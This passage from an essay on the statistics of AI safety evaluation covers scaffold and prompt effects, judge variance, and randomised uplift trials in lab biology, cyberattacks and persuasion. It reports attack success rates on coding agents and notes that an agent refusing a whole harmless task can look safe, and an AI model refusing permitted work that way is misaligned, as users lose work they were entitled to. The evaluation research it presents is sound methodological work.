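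An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent, so *V3AST-Bench* (2026) pairs risky coding tasks with "capability twins", which test whether the agent can do the same kind of work. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the twins, yet their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points, a gap that competence at the work is unlikely to explain. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack, and whether it completed the user's task. An agent that refuses an entire harmless task can score well on the first measure while being useless to the user.

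Pooling can cause a problem here, as it did for Gemini. *V3AST-Bench* pools some of each model's results across the scaffolds that model supports. If two models support different scaffolds, the difference between their pooled rates may be partly due to the scaffolds.

Even when the scaffold stays the same, an evaluator's ordinary choices can decide which of two models looks safer. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment benchmarks, varying settings such as the randomness of the output and whether the model reasons before answering. On every benchmark, changing the settings alone could change the verdict on a pair of models. The researchers claim only that reversals exist within the settings they tried, and they do not estimate how common reversals are in actual use. Their result refutes what philosophers call contextual unanimity for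 some pairs of models, but it does not establish the average effect.

The experiments disagree more about whether the model or the scaffold has the larger effect. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, concludes that security depends mainly on the model and that the scaffold only adjusts it. Yin and colleagues, whom Gringras cites, found the opposite for 750 tasks with embodied agents. Both may be right about their own tests, because the answer depends on how much the models differ and how much the scaffolds differ. If three carefully trained models are tested in one good scaffold and one bad one, for example, the scaffold will look decisive. A more useful figure for someone choosing a model is the difference between the candidates in each scaffold that person might use.

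## Studies that vary prompt wording and judges

Gringras measured a 7.3 pp loss of safety for map-reduce, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1 pp. That interval allows for chance in the choice of questions but treats the four benchmarks as fixed, so it supports a firm conclusion only about those four. To estimate how map-reduce affects safety benchmarks in general, a reader has to treat the four as a sample. Their effects ranged from −19.4 to +6.7 pp, and the usual interval for the mean runs from about −23 to +13 pp, so the data support almost no conclusion about other benchmarks.

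Statisticians call the levels of a factor *fixed* when those levels are the only ones of interest, and *random* when they are a sample from a larger set. Evaluators have to decide which applies to their prompts and judges.

### Fixed and sampled prompts

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the choice with two possible titles for an imaginary paper on brain scans. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly all researchers would prefer the second title, but it needs a statistical test that treats the six words as a sample.

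The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised this problem in 1964. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, it became prominent through Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers commonly compared a difference with the variation among participants but ignored the variation among words. A few unusual words could then produce a "significant" difference that would vanish with other words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the false-positive rate could, in extreme cases, be at least ten times the intended rate. With an intended rate of 5%, at least half of the experiments with no real difference to find would report one.

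Tal Yarkoni's paper on the "generalizability crisis" (2020) extended the argument from words to tasks, laboratories and any other conditions that psychologists hold constant but leave out of their conclusions. Daniël Lakens objected that researchers do not generalise from samples, because they state a hypothesis in advance and use the data only to test it. Yarkoni rejected this defence in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*. His reply also applies to AI evaluation, because an evaluator who reports a confidence interval is generalising beyond the recorded runs. Readers need to know what the evaluator is generalising to.

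Treating prompts as fixed is right for a bank that will use only one system prompt. But a benchmark author who writes one prompt and reports that model A is safer than model B is usually making a claim that also covers untested prompts.

### The variance of a difference between two models

A simple model shows how much uncertainty the second claim adds. Let Y_mp be the measured harm rate of model m with prompt p:

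Y_mp = μ + α_m + β_p + γ_mp + ε_mp.

Here μ is the overall mean and α_m is the model's average difference from it. The prompt term β_p raises or lowers every model's rate equally. The interaction γ_mp is the extra harm this prompt brings out in this model, and ε_mp is chance error from the limited number of runs.

If models a and b receive the same prompt, the difference between their rates is

d_p = (α_a − α_b) + (γ_ap − γ_bp) + (ε_ap − ε_bp).

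The prompt term has cancelled. Now suppose that the evaluator draws k prompts at random and runs each model n times per prompt, with a fresh request each time. Let σ²_γ be the variance of the interaction and σ² the variance of a single run. If all the terms are independent, the average difference over the k prompts has variance

2σ²_γ/k + 2σ²/(kn).

Both terms count as error when the prompts are sampled. When the prompts are fixed, only the second term does, because the interactions are then part of the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. More runs per prompt reduce the second term, but only more prompts reduce the first.

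The table assumes 2,000 runs per model, a harm rate of about 10% (so σ is 30 pp) and interactions with a standard deviation of 3 pp.

| Prompts × runs per prompt | Standard error, prompts fixed | Standard error, prompts sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2,000 | 0.9 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 10 × 200 | 0.9 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 100 × 20 | 0.9 pp | 1.0 pp |

A difference of 3 pp on one prompt would be clear evidence about that prompt but very weak evidence about prompts in general. An evaluator with only one prompt also cannot estimate σ_γ, so the results give no sign that this uncertainty is missing. Spreading the same runs over 100 prompts removes most of the problem with little extra effort.

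If the evaluator reuses the same n requests with every prompt, the variance includes another term for requests that one model handles worse than the other. The evaluator can reduce that term by adding requests but not by adding prompts.

The cancellation of β_p resembles a point that the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers made in reply to Clark. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, carefully matching or counterbalancing the words greatly reduces the bias in the usual test. A noun cannot also serve as a verb in Clark's kind of experiment, but an evaluator can send every prompt to both models, which removes β_p completely and leaves the interaction.

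### Twelve ways to instruct a judge

Zhang's April 2026 experiment with judge prompts shows how much cancels in practice. Half of the twelve prompts told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall verdict. Within each half, three prompts gave the judge an expert persona and three did not. The three prompts in each of the four groups differed only in surface wording.

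DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the twelve prompts, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (pp). Rewording prompts within a single group changed the rate by up to 20.1 pp. Averaged over all six target models, the range was 13.4 pp across the twelve prompts and 10.8 pp within the most variable group. The planned differences between prompts had less effect on the average rate. It was 13.6% with overall verdicts and 10.7% with claim-by-claim assessment, and 12.9% with neutral prompts and 11.4% with personas.

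In each group, the third wording produced the highest rate for DeepSeek. Zhang suggests that the persona in some of these prompts, a "seasoned content safety specialist", might make the judge stricter. But the neutral third wordings have no persona and produced equally high rates, so the persona cannot be the whole explanation.

The rankings changed much less than the rates. The next table gives the differences between pairs of models, calculated from the published rates. Its last column is Zhang's reversal rate.

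| Harm rate of first model minus second | Range over 12 wordings | Higher / tied / lower | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 minus Claude Sonnet | −1.8 to +7.2 pp | 9 / 1 / 2 | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet minus Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 to +6.6 pp | 11 / 0 / 1 | 67.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 minus GPT-4.1 | 0.0 to +12.5 pp | 11 / 1 / 0 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 minus MiniMax M2 | 0.0 to +5.0 pp | 11 / 1 / 0 | 51.5% |
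| DeepSeek V3 minus Claude Sonnet | +8.5 to +15.7 pp | 12 / 0 / 0 | at most 1% |

Only three of the twelve wordings clearly changed the order of the models, each time by swapping two adjacent models. The average rank correlation between wordings (Kendall's τ) was 0.89. For comparison, swapping one adjacent pair among six models gives a τ of 0.87.

The reversal rates look more alarming because Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted a reversal whenever a pair of models ranked differently under any two of the twelve wordings. Adding wordings therefore makes a reversal more likely. Kimi had a lower rate than Sonnet under eleven of the wordings, so their reversal rate of 67.9% does not mean that their order is close to random. However, MiniMax's reversal rate of 51.5% against GPT-4.1 is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that MiniMax's place as the safest model is stable.

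Most of the effect of a wording cancels out of the comparison when the same judge scores both models. Across the twelve wordings, the standard deviation is 6.1 pp for both GLM-5's rate and Sonnet's, but only 2.4 pp for the difference between them. If two laboratories each tested one model with their own wording, drawn at random from the twelve, the standard deviation of the difference would be 8.6 pp.

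GLM-5's average difference from Sonnet is +1.9 pp. Treating the twelve wordings as a random sample gives an interval of about 0.4 to 3.4 pp, but this interval is unreliable for two reasons. First, the choice of 400 requests adds a standard error of up to 2.5 pp, so the sign is uncertain for other requests. Second, the wordings are not a random sample, because one researcher wrote them to fill a planned grid. GLM-5 is 3.8 pp worse than Sonnet on average when the judge works claim by claim, and almost exactly level when the judge gives an overall verdict. The structure of the judge's task explains more of the variation in this difference than surface wording does, although surface wording explains most of the variation in each model's rate.

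Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, had a swing of 39.6 percentage points, while no other category had a swing above 5.4 points. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, so a reader concerned with weapons can discount much of the instability. But the swing for chemical and biological requests was still 4.3 points, compared with an average harm rate of 5.5%.

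### Changing the judge model

Zhang also tried three judge models but gave each different prompts, so their rates of harmful labels don't by themselves show which judge was strictest. GLM-5, which judged all the third wordings, labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax. Sonnet's labels from the main experiment, in which it used all twelve prompts, allow a fairer comparison.

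| Judge prompts | Sonnet as judge | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| The four third wordings | 17.0% | GLM-5: 14.2% |
| First and second wordings, overall verdict | 11.6% | MiniMax M2: 8.6% |

GLM-5 is about 3 percentage points more lenient than Sonnet on the same prompts. It appeared stricter because its prompts used wordings that also produce high rates with Sonnet. Prompt wording confounded the comparison between the judges, and holding it fixed reversed the result.

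Zhang excluded the roughly 4.6% of Sonnet's labels that were unreadable. A check that counted these labels as harmful or as safe did not change the main conclusions. But the check may not cover the main data, because it starts from a swing of 6.4 percentage points for GLM-5, compared with 18.6 in the main results, and its figures resemble those of the experiment with three judge models.

These results don't show which wording is right, because the study has no human labels. Even a small set would help. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes a software package that can use human labels to correct a judge's results, but it reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 labels. In a comparison of two models, the human labels should cover responses from both, since a judge may make different mistakes on each.

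### Scoring rules that react to style

A scoring error that is the same size for both conditions cancels when they are compared, as β_p does, but Gringras found several errors that remain because they depend on how a model or scaffold writes.

An early version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* detected refusals by searching for keywords. The keyword scorer's labels agreed poorly with those of the judge model that replaced it (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Keeping the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline requests fell by 14.2 percentage points under a scaffold when scored by keywords, but rose by 3.6 points when scored by the judge. The keyword scorer also flagged 39.3% of intermediate model calls as leaking information they should have withheld,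 while the judge flagged 4.4%. Scaffolds make models write more, and the keyword scorer tended to label long reasoning as partial compliance. This error affects scaffolded runs more than direct ones, so it looks like an effect of the scaffold.

Simple scoring programs can make similar mistakes. Llama 4 often reasons before it answers, and reading its last answer marker instead of its first raised its measured accuracy on one set of BBQ runs from 76.7% to 93.0%. The change made little difference to the other models. In a side experiment, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter. Correcting it reduced the gap between two commercial frameworks, one of which encouraged long answers, from 48 pp to 15 pp. Gringras found the error by reading raw responses after the planned statistical checks had failed to reveal it.

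Unreadable answers raise the same problem. Dropping them instead of counting them as unsafe shrinks Opus's loss under map-reduce from 14.7 to 10.7 pp. It also widens Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 from 3.8 to 7.4 pp, because 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce answers were unreadable, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.2's. The two models are then compared on slightly different sets of questions, which depend on the models' own behaviour.

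### Estimating scores over a hundred prompts

Running every model with every prompt soon becomes expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed PromptEval, which uses a small share of the runs to estimate how a model's score varies over a large set of prompt templates. Earlier researchers had found that the same model's accuracy on the same task could differ by up to 76 points between templates, and some had suggested reporting the average over many templates.

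PromptEval borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Here the templates take the place of the pupils. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer to question j with template i is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j))),

where θ_i describes how well the template works and β_j how hard the question is. The method has four steps:

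1. Choose pairs of template and question so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on those pairs only.
3. Estimate every θ and β by logistic regression.
4. Predict the missing answers and calculate a score for each template.

Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the scores of 100 prompt templates on the general-knowledge test MMLU, using as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as a low-end result for an inexperienced user. They also applied the method to prompts for judge models, so it suits the problem that Zhang studied.

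The percentiles weight all templates equally, so the 5th percentile describes inexperienced users only if their prompts resemble the worst templates in the set. Subtracting one model's 5th percentile from another's, like subtracting their worst cases, may compare the models under different prompts. To estimate the effect of changing the model, an evaluator should predict both models' scores for each template, subtract one score from the other, and report the distribution of the differences.

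The simple model also assumes that a good template helps equally with every question, as measured on the formula's scale. A template that makes a model refuse dangerous requests but also mishandle harmless ones would break this assumption. For safety tests, evaluators would have to check that the assumption holds before trusting the predicted answers.

### Generalizability theory

Prompts, judges, scaffolds and benchmarks can all vary in the same study. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed a general method for such cases, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book on the dependability of behavioural measurements. If several examiners mark several essays by each pupil, the method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from lasting differences between pupils, and how much comes from examiners or essays that suit some pupils better than others.

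Gringras applied it with models in place of pupils, and with scaffolds and benchmarks in place of examiners and essays. The reliability coefficient G for the average score over s scaffolds and b benchmarks is

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_(model × scaffold)/s + σ²_(model × benchmark)/b + σ²_residual/(sb)).

G is 1 if the models would keep the same relative positions with any other scaffolds and benchmarks of the same kind, and 0 if their positions depend entirely on the ones chosen. For five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that a single composite safety score is no basis for deciding to deploy a model.

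The estimated standard deviation between models is about 2.6 percentage points (pp). With G at 0.251, the error in each composite score has a standard deviation of about 4.5 pp, so a difference between two models has a standard error of about 6.4 pp. Nearly all of this error comes from the interaction between model and benchmark. Doubling the number of scaffolds and tripling the number of benchmarks would raise G to a projected 0.51, and tripling the benchmarks alone would raise it to almost the same value.

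The estimate changes substantially with the data and method used. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero on the data before exclusions. A different method that keeps all six models gives 0.37. The interval is wide mainly because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ. The projections depend on the same estimates.

G also depends on which models the study includes. If the five models had differed twice as much and the errors had stayed the same, G would have been about 0.57. A low G can therefore mean that the models are similarly safe rather than that the test is poor. For choosing between two particular models, the standard error of their difference is more useful than G.

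### A small share of variance can be a large effect

Gringras also divided the variation in individual answers among the parts of the experiment. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of it, the interaction between model and benchmark 1.9%, the model 1.5%, and the scaffold 0.5%. The small shares for the model and the scaffold do not imply that either matters little.

One reason is arithmetical. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation between such answers remains even when the conditions are the same. If half the runs have a safe rate of p₁ and half have p₂, and the overall rate is p, the condition explains this share of the variance:

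(p₁ − p₂)² / (4p(1 − p)).

If the safe rates under two conditions are 90% and 80%, the condition accounts for 0.01/(4 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 2%, of the variance, even though switching from the first to the second doubles the number of unsafe answers. Similarly, the scaffold's published share is 0.5%, and the differences between the four configurations' average safe rates account for about 0.4% of the variance, yet map-reduce produces one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

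Effects with opposite signs can reduce the share to zero. Take two models and two prompts with these harm rates:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 10% | 20% |

Both models average 20%, and so do both prompts. The model and the prompt each explain 0% of the variance, and their interaction explains about 6%. Yet changing the model changes the harm rate by 20 pp with either prompt, in opposite directions. The sycophancy results were similar. Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 16.8 pp for Opus and raised it by 18.8 pp for Llama 4, but changed the pooled rate by only 0.4 pp.

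The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument in 1974 against attempts to divide human traits into a share for genes and a share for environment. One genotype may do better than another in one environment and worse in a different one, so the average effect of genotype depends on how common each environment is. A share of variance describes the population studied, and it can change with the population even though every gene works as before. The philosopher Robert Northcott has argued more generally that the analysis of variance does not measure the strength of a cause, which depends on what would have happened without that cause.

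The same objection applies to saying that benchmark choice matters 33 times as much as the scaffold. Both figures are correct shares of variance, but of the two, only the scaffold is something a company could change to make its product safer. The benchmark's share is large because the benchmarks test different things and differ in difficulty. With direct calls, 90.8% of answers were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. A harder sycophancy test would increase the benchmark's share without changing what any scaffold does. Gringras warns against reading the 0.5% as proof that scaffolds are safe, and notes that the choice of scaffold changed DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score by as much as 47.5 percentage points.

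### Hierarchical models

Psycholinguists eventually replaced Clark's special tests with regression models that allow for variation among participants and words at the same time. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends these multilevel, or hierarchical, models over the older procedures. For evaluation data, one might write

log-odds of a harmful response = μ + α_m + β_p + γ_mp + δ_i,

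where δ_i is the difficulty of request i and the other terms are as before. The analyst estimates the effect of each model, and assumes that the prompt, interaction and request terms each come from a bell curve whose width the data determine. The width of the curve for γ_mp shows how far the comparison between models depends on the prompt.

*LearnLM* (2024), Google's evaluation of an AI tutor, used hierarchical regressions because each participant tried every system several times and each expert rated every system several times. Treating those ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain.

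NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models applies a related method, generalized linear mixed models, to benchmarks. It estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the analysis covered 22 models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual questions. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES package, released in 2025, fits hierarchical models with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity. This makes estimates possible with few runs, but the result then depends more on the prior.

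Hierarchical models improve uncertain estimates by pulling them towards the average. Suppose model A's effect on harm averages +2 pp over many prompts and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 pp. For one new prompt, a small test measures +10 pp with a standard error of 4 pp. The test result gets a weight of 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36, so the estimate for that prompt is 2 + 0.36 × (10 − 2) = 4.9 pp.

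Shrinking the estimate for a new prompt towards the average is sensible if the prompt is of the same kind as the others. It can mislead if the setting differs for a known reason, such as a scaffold that drops the answer options before the model sees them. The estimate of a large, real increase in harm would then shrink towards the average of settings without that fault. An analyst can give such a scaffold its own fixed effect and use a bell curve only for the effects of interchangeable wordings. Four scaffolds or three judges are too few to estimate the width of a bell curve well.

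Whether an interaction seems to strengthen or weaken an effect can also depend on the scale the analyst chooses. Between Zhang's most lenient and strictest wordings for DeepSeek, the gap between its harmful response rate and Claude Sonnet's grew from 8.5 to 15.7 percentage points, while its odds of a harmful response fell from 3.0 to 2.2 times Sonnet's. A company that wants to know how many more harmful responses to expect needs the difference in percentage points. An analyst who fits a statistical model in log-odds should therefore convert the result to percentage points, using the prompts and requests to which the claim applies.

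## Randomised trials in which people use the model

In the experiments described so far, the evaluator writes the prompts, but in a trial with people, the participants write their own and rephrase a question or give up depending on how the model answers. A participant's skill is part of the evaluation setting because it exists before the trial starts. The prompts depend partly on the model's earlier answers, so they are a mediator of the model's effect.

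Most of these trials are human uplift studies, in which the control group has no access to a model but can normally use the internet. They tend to be small. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants.

### Offering a model and using it

Researchers can randomise the offer of a model, but they cannot make people use it. Let Z equal 1 for people who are offered access and 0 for the control group. The effect of the offer is

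E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0].

The *intention-to-treat* effect is the difference in outcomes between people randomly assigned to be offered the model and people assigned not to be. Everyone is counted in their assigned group, including people who ignore the model, drop out or break the rules, so the groups differ only by chance and by the offer. The effect is useful for deciding whether to make a model available, since some of the people who get access will ignore it too.

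The effect of actually using the model is harder to estimate. Comparing users with non-users won't do, because hard-working people may both use the model more and succeed more often without it. The random offer provides a way round this. Let D equal 1 for people who use a model. Under certain conditions, the effect of use is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]).

Suppose that 16% of the people offered a model complete a task, compared with 10% of the control group. A model is used by 80% of the first group and, against the rules, by 20% of the control group. The effect of the offer is 6 percentage points (pp). Because the offer raised use by 60 pp, the effect of use is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 pp. This estimate applies only to the 60% of people whose behaviour the offer changed, and the effect on the 20% who would use a model anyway and the 20% who never would remains unknown.

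The calculation needs a random offer that changes how many people use a model. It also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages, and that the offer affects the outcome only through use. This last assumption fails if disappointment makes people in the control group try less hard. It also fails if researchers define "use" too narrowly. If only 40% of the group offered the model and none of the control group count as heavy users, dividing 6 pp by 0.4 gives 15 pp, which wrongly attributes light users' gains to heavy use. Use is a compound treatment, since it can mean one question or weeks of conversation.

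Control groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, notes that search engines now include AI output and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Both tend to shrink the measured effect of offering the model. Trials in which people choose the tasks have a different problem. *Cyborg evals* quotes METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, as reporting in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial can then estimate the effect only on the remaining tasks, where AI may help less, and adjusting for how much people used AI cannot recover the effect on the tasks held back.

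### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work that has both legitimate and harmful uses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. After everyone took a four-hour course in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only.

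The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference of −1.4 pp (95% interval roughly −10 to +7 pp). The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the interval excludes a gain that large. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore weak evidence that access to models makes no difference.

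Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that access helps. For the core sequence, the hierarchical model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also draws on the separate tasks, in most of which the group with AI models did better. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is suggestive evidence rather than a planned test. The absolute change depends on the baseline success rate, since multiplying by 1.42 turns 5% into about 7% and 50% into 71%.

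Only four people in the control group reported using AI, all occasionally, so in this trial the effect of offering access should be close to the effect of having used a model at all. On the core task that most participants completed, access raised success by 13.5 percentage points among all participants and by 17.2 points among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The 17.2-point increase was statistically significant on the trial's one-sided test, while the 13.5-point increase narrowly missed significance.

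The 17.2 pp figure selects people by attendance, and a single recorded search or query was enough to count as engaged, so it should not be read as the effect of actual use. Attendance may itself depend on access, for example if a model keeps a struggling participant from giving up. The groups may therefore differ in who stayed, even though 64 people remained in each.

Use of the model ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Heavier users did not succeed significantly more often on the same task, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and benefit. I put less weight on this comparison because nobody randomised the amount of use. People who are stuck may ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

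The next table sets out which claims about "the model" the trial supports.

| Claim | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| Access to mid-2025 models did not give novices like these the gain of about 22 pp that the researchers had planned for | Yes |
| Access makes no difference to novices | No, because the intervals allow a loss or a substantial gain |
| One of the models is safer than another | No, because participants chose freely among them, and two more arrived during the trial |
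| The models as released to the public give the same help | No, because the developers' safety classifiers were off |
| Experienced biologists would gain little | No, because the trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Newer models, or models with specialised tools, would add little | No, because the trial tested neither |

The comparator and the tasks also limit what the result shows. The control group could use the whole internet except AI, and both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether a model helps people to obtain equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises treating any such trial as evidence about one configuration of users, tasks and AI system.

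Novices gained far more in a study of computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 novices with and without access to several models, most of them also from mid-2025. Accuracy was about 5% without access and 17% with it. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.4. Assignment to the two conditions was less strict than in the laboratory trial, because ten participants alternated between them in a fixed order.

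The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 49% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with access scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A benchmark score for the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a user will achieve with it.

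### AI persuaders against expert humans

For someone who wants to know whether AI will out-argue the people who now run campaigns, comparing AI with human persuaders is more useful than comparing it with no access. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. They were randomly assigned to an AI system or a human and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

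| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The last row uses the AI result from the coaching experiment alone, and the other rows use an average over three experiments. That average is about 12.9 pp above the control chat. So the effect of the same AI systems is about 12.9 pp when they replace small talk, 8.2 pp when they replace an ordinary person and 4.6 pp when they replace an elite debater.

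The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters prepared for hours. In the coaching experiment, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching raised their effect by only 1.0 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero.

Limiting the AI to human speed and message length mattered much more, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, with an interval of −1.7 to +1.6 pp). Without the limits, the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words per message, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that the volume of claims explains most of the AI's advantage. Because the limits changed speed, length and content together,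 the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims. It does show that the lead depends on a setting that a messaging platform could change.

These results are averages over models, topics and people. "AI" pools models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all prompted to supply information. The ten policy positions were those on which the debaters expected to argue best, so the average reflects their preferences rather than the issues that campaigns contest. The AI led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was also statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups formed by dividing the audience in 14 ways. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 pp) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 pp), perhaps partly because people who already leaned towards it had less room to move. The direction of the effect is therefore quite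 stable across the topics and people tested, although its size varies about threefold.

The audience were all paid online participants, and the analysis covers only those who were matched with a partner and gave a final rating. In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations than out of the human ones. The lead remained under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

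The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 pp and the canvassers by 6.6 pp. The researchers used only this model because it had performed best earlier, so the 14.7 pp difference between the AI and the canvassers is an effect of their best model, while the earlier results are averages across models.

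The estimated effect also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### Trials that vary the user or the model

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of cyberattack skills that RAND, a research institute, ran for the UK AI Security Institute. RAND recruited 157 participants at several levels of skill and gave half of them access to AI models. The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 percentage points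 among technical participants.

The 13 pp gap is weak evidence that novices gain more. If the participants had been split equally by skill, each of the four groups (novice or skilled, with or without AI) would have had about 39 people, and the gap would have a standard error of 13 to 16 pp for completion rates between 20% and 50%. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call the evidence limited. Task difficulty could also produce such a gap, because skilled people have less to gain on an easy attack that many of them can complete unaided. On the harder attacks, almost nobody succeeded with or without AI.

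Half of the participants with access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The result therefore depends partly on how persistent users are. Unlike the laboratory trial, this trial tested models with their safeguards in place. The result also depends on the models available in 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 AI had made such skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise.

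By contrast, the training company Hack The Box found larger gains among experienced teams when it compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that did not, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But the teams were apparently not randomised, and the experienced teams that adopted AI may already have been unusually good.

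Trials that compare models with each other are rarer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one controlled trial in which participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures share a control group, people did about 1.5 times as well with Opus as with Sonnet, but the trial reported only descriptive ratios. *Cyborg evals* proposes making such comparisons routine by giving some people the current generation of models and others the next. This design would need no control group without AI and would measure the effect of swapping models when people use them, but it would not measure how much risk either model adds beyond that of the internet alone.

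### Averages over novices and the few skilled users

Critics can object that trials with novices recruit the wrong people. Suppose that access to the model raises the chance of success at some dangerous task from 10% to 40% for skilled people and does nothing for anyone else. If 2% of the participants are skilled, the average effect in the trial is 0.6 percentage points, which no trial of ordinary size would detect. If 20% of the people who would attempt the task are skilled, the average effect for that population is 6 percentage points, so relying on the trial would understate the average effect tenfold.

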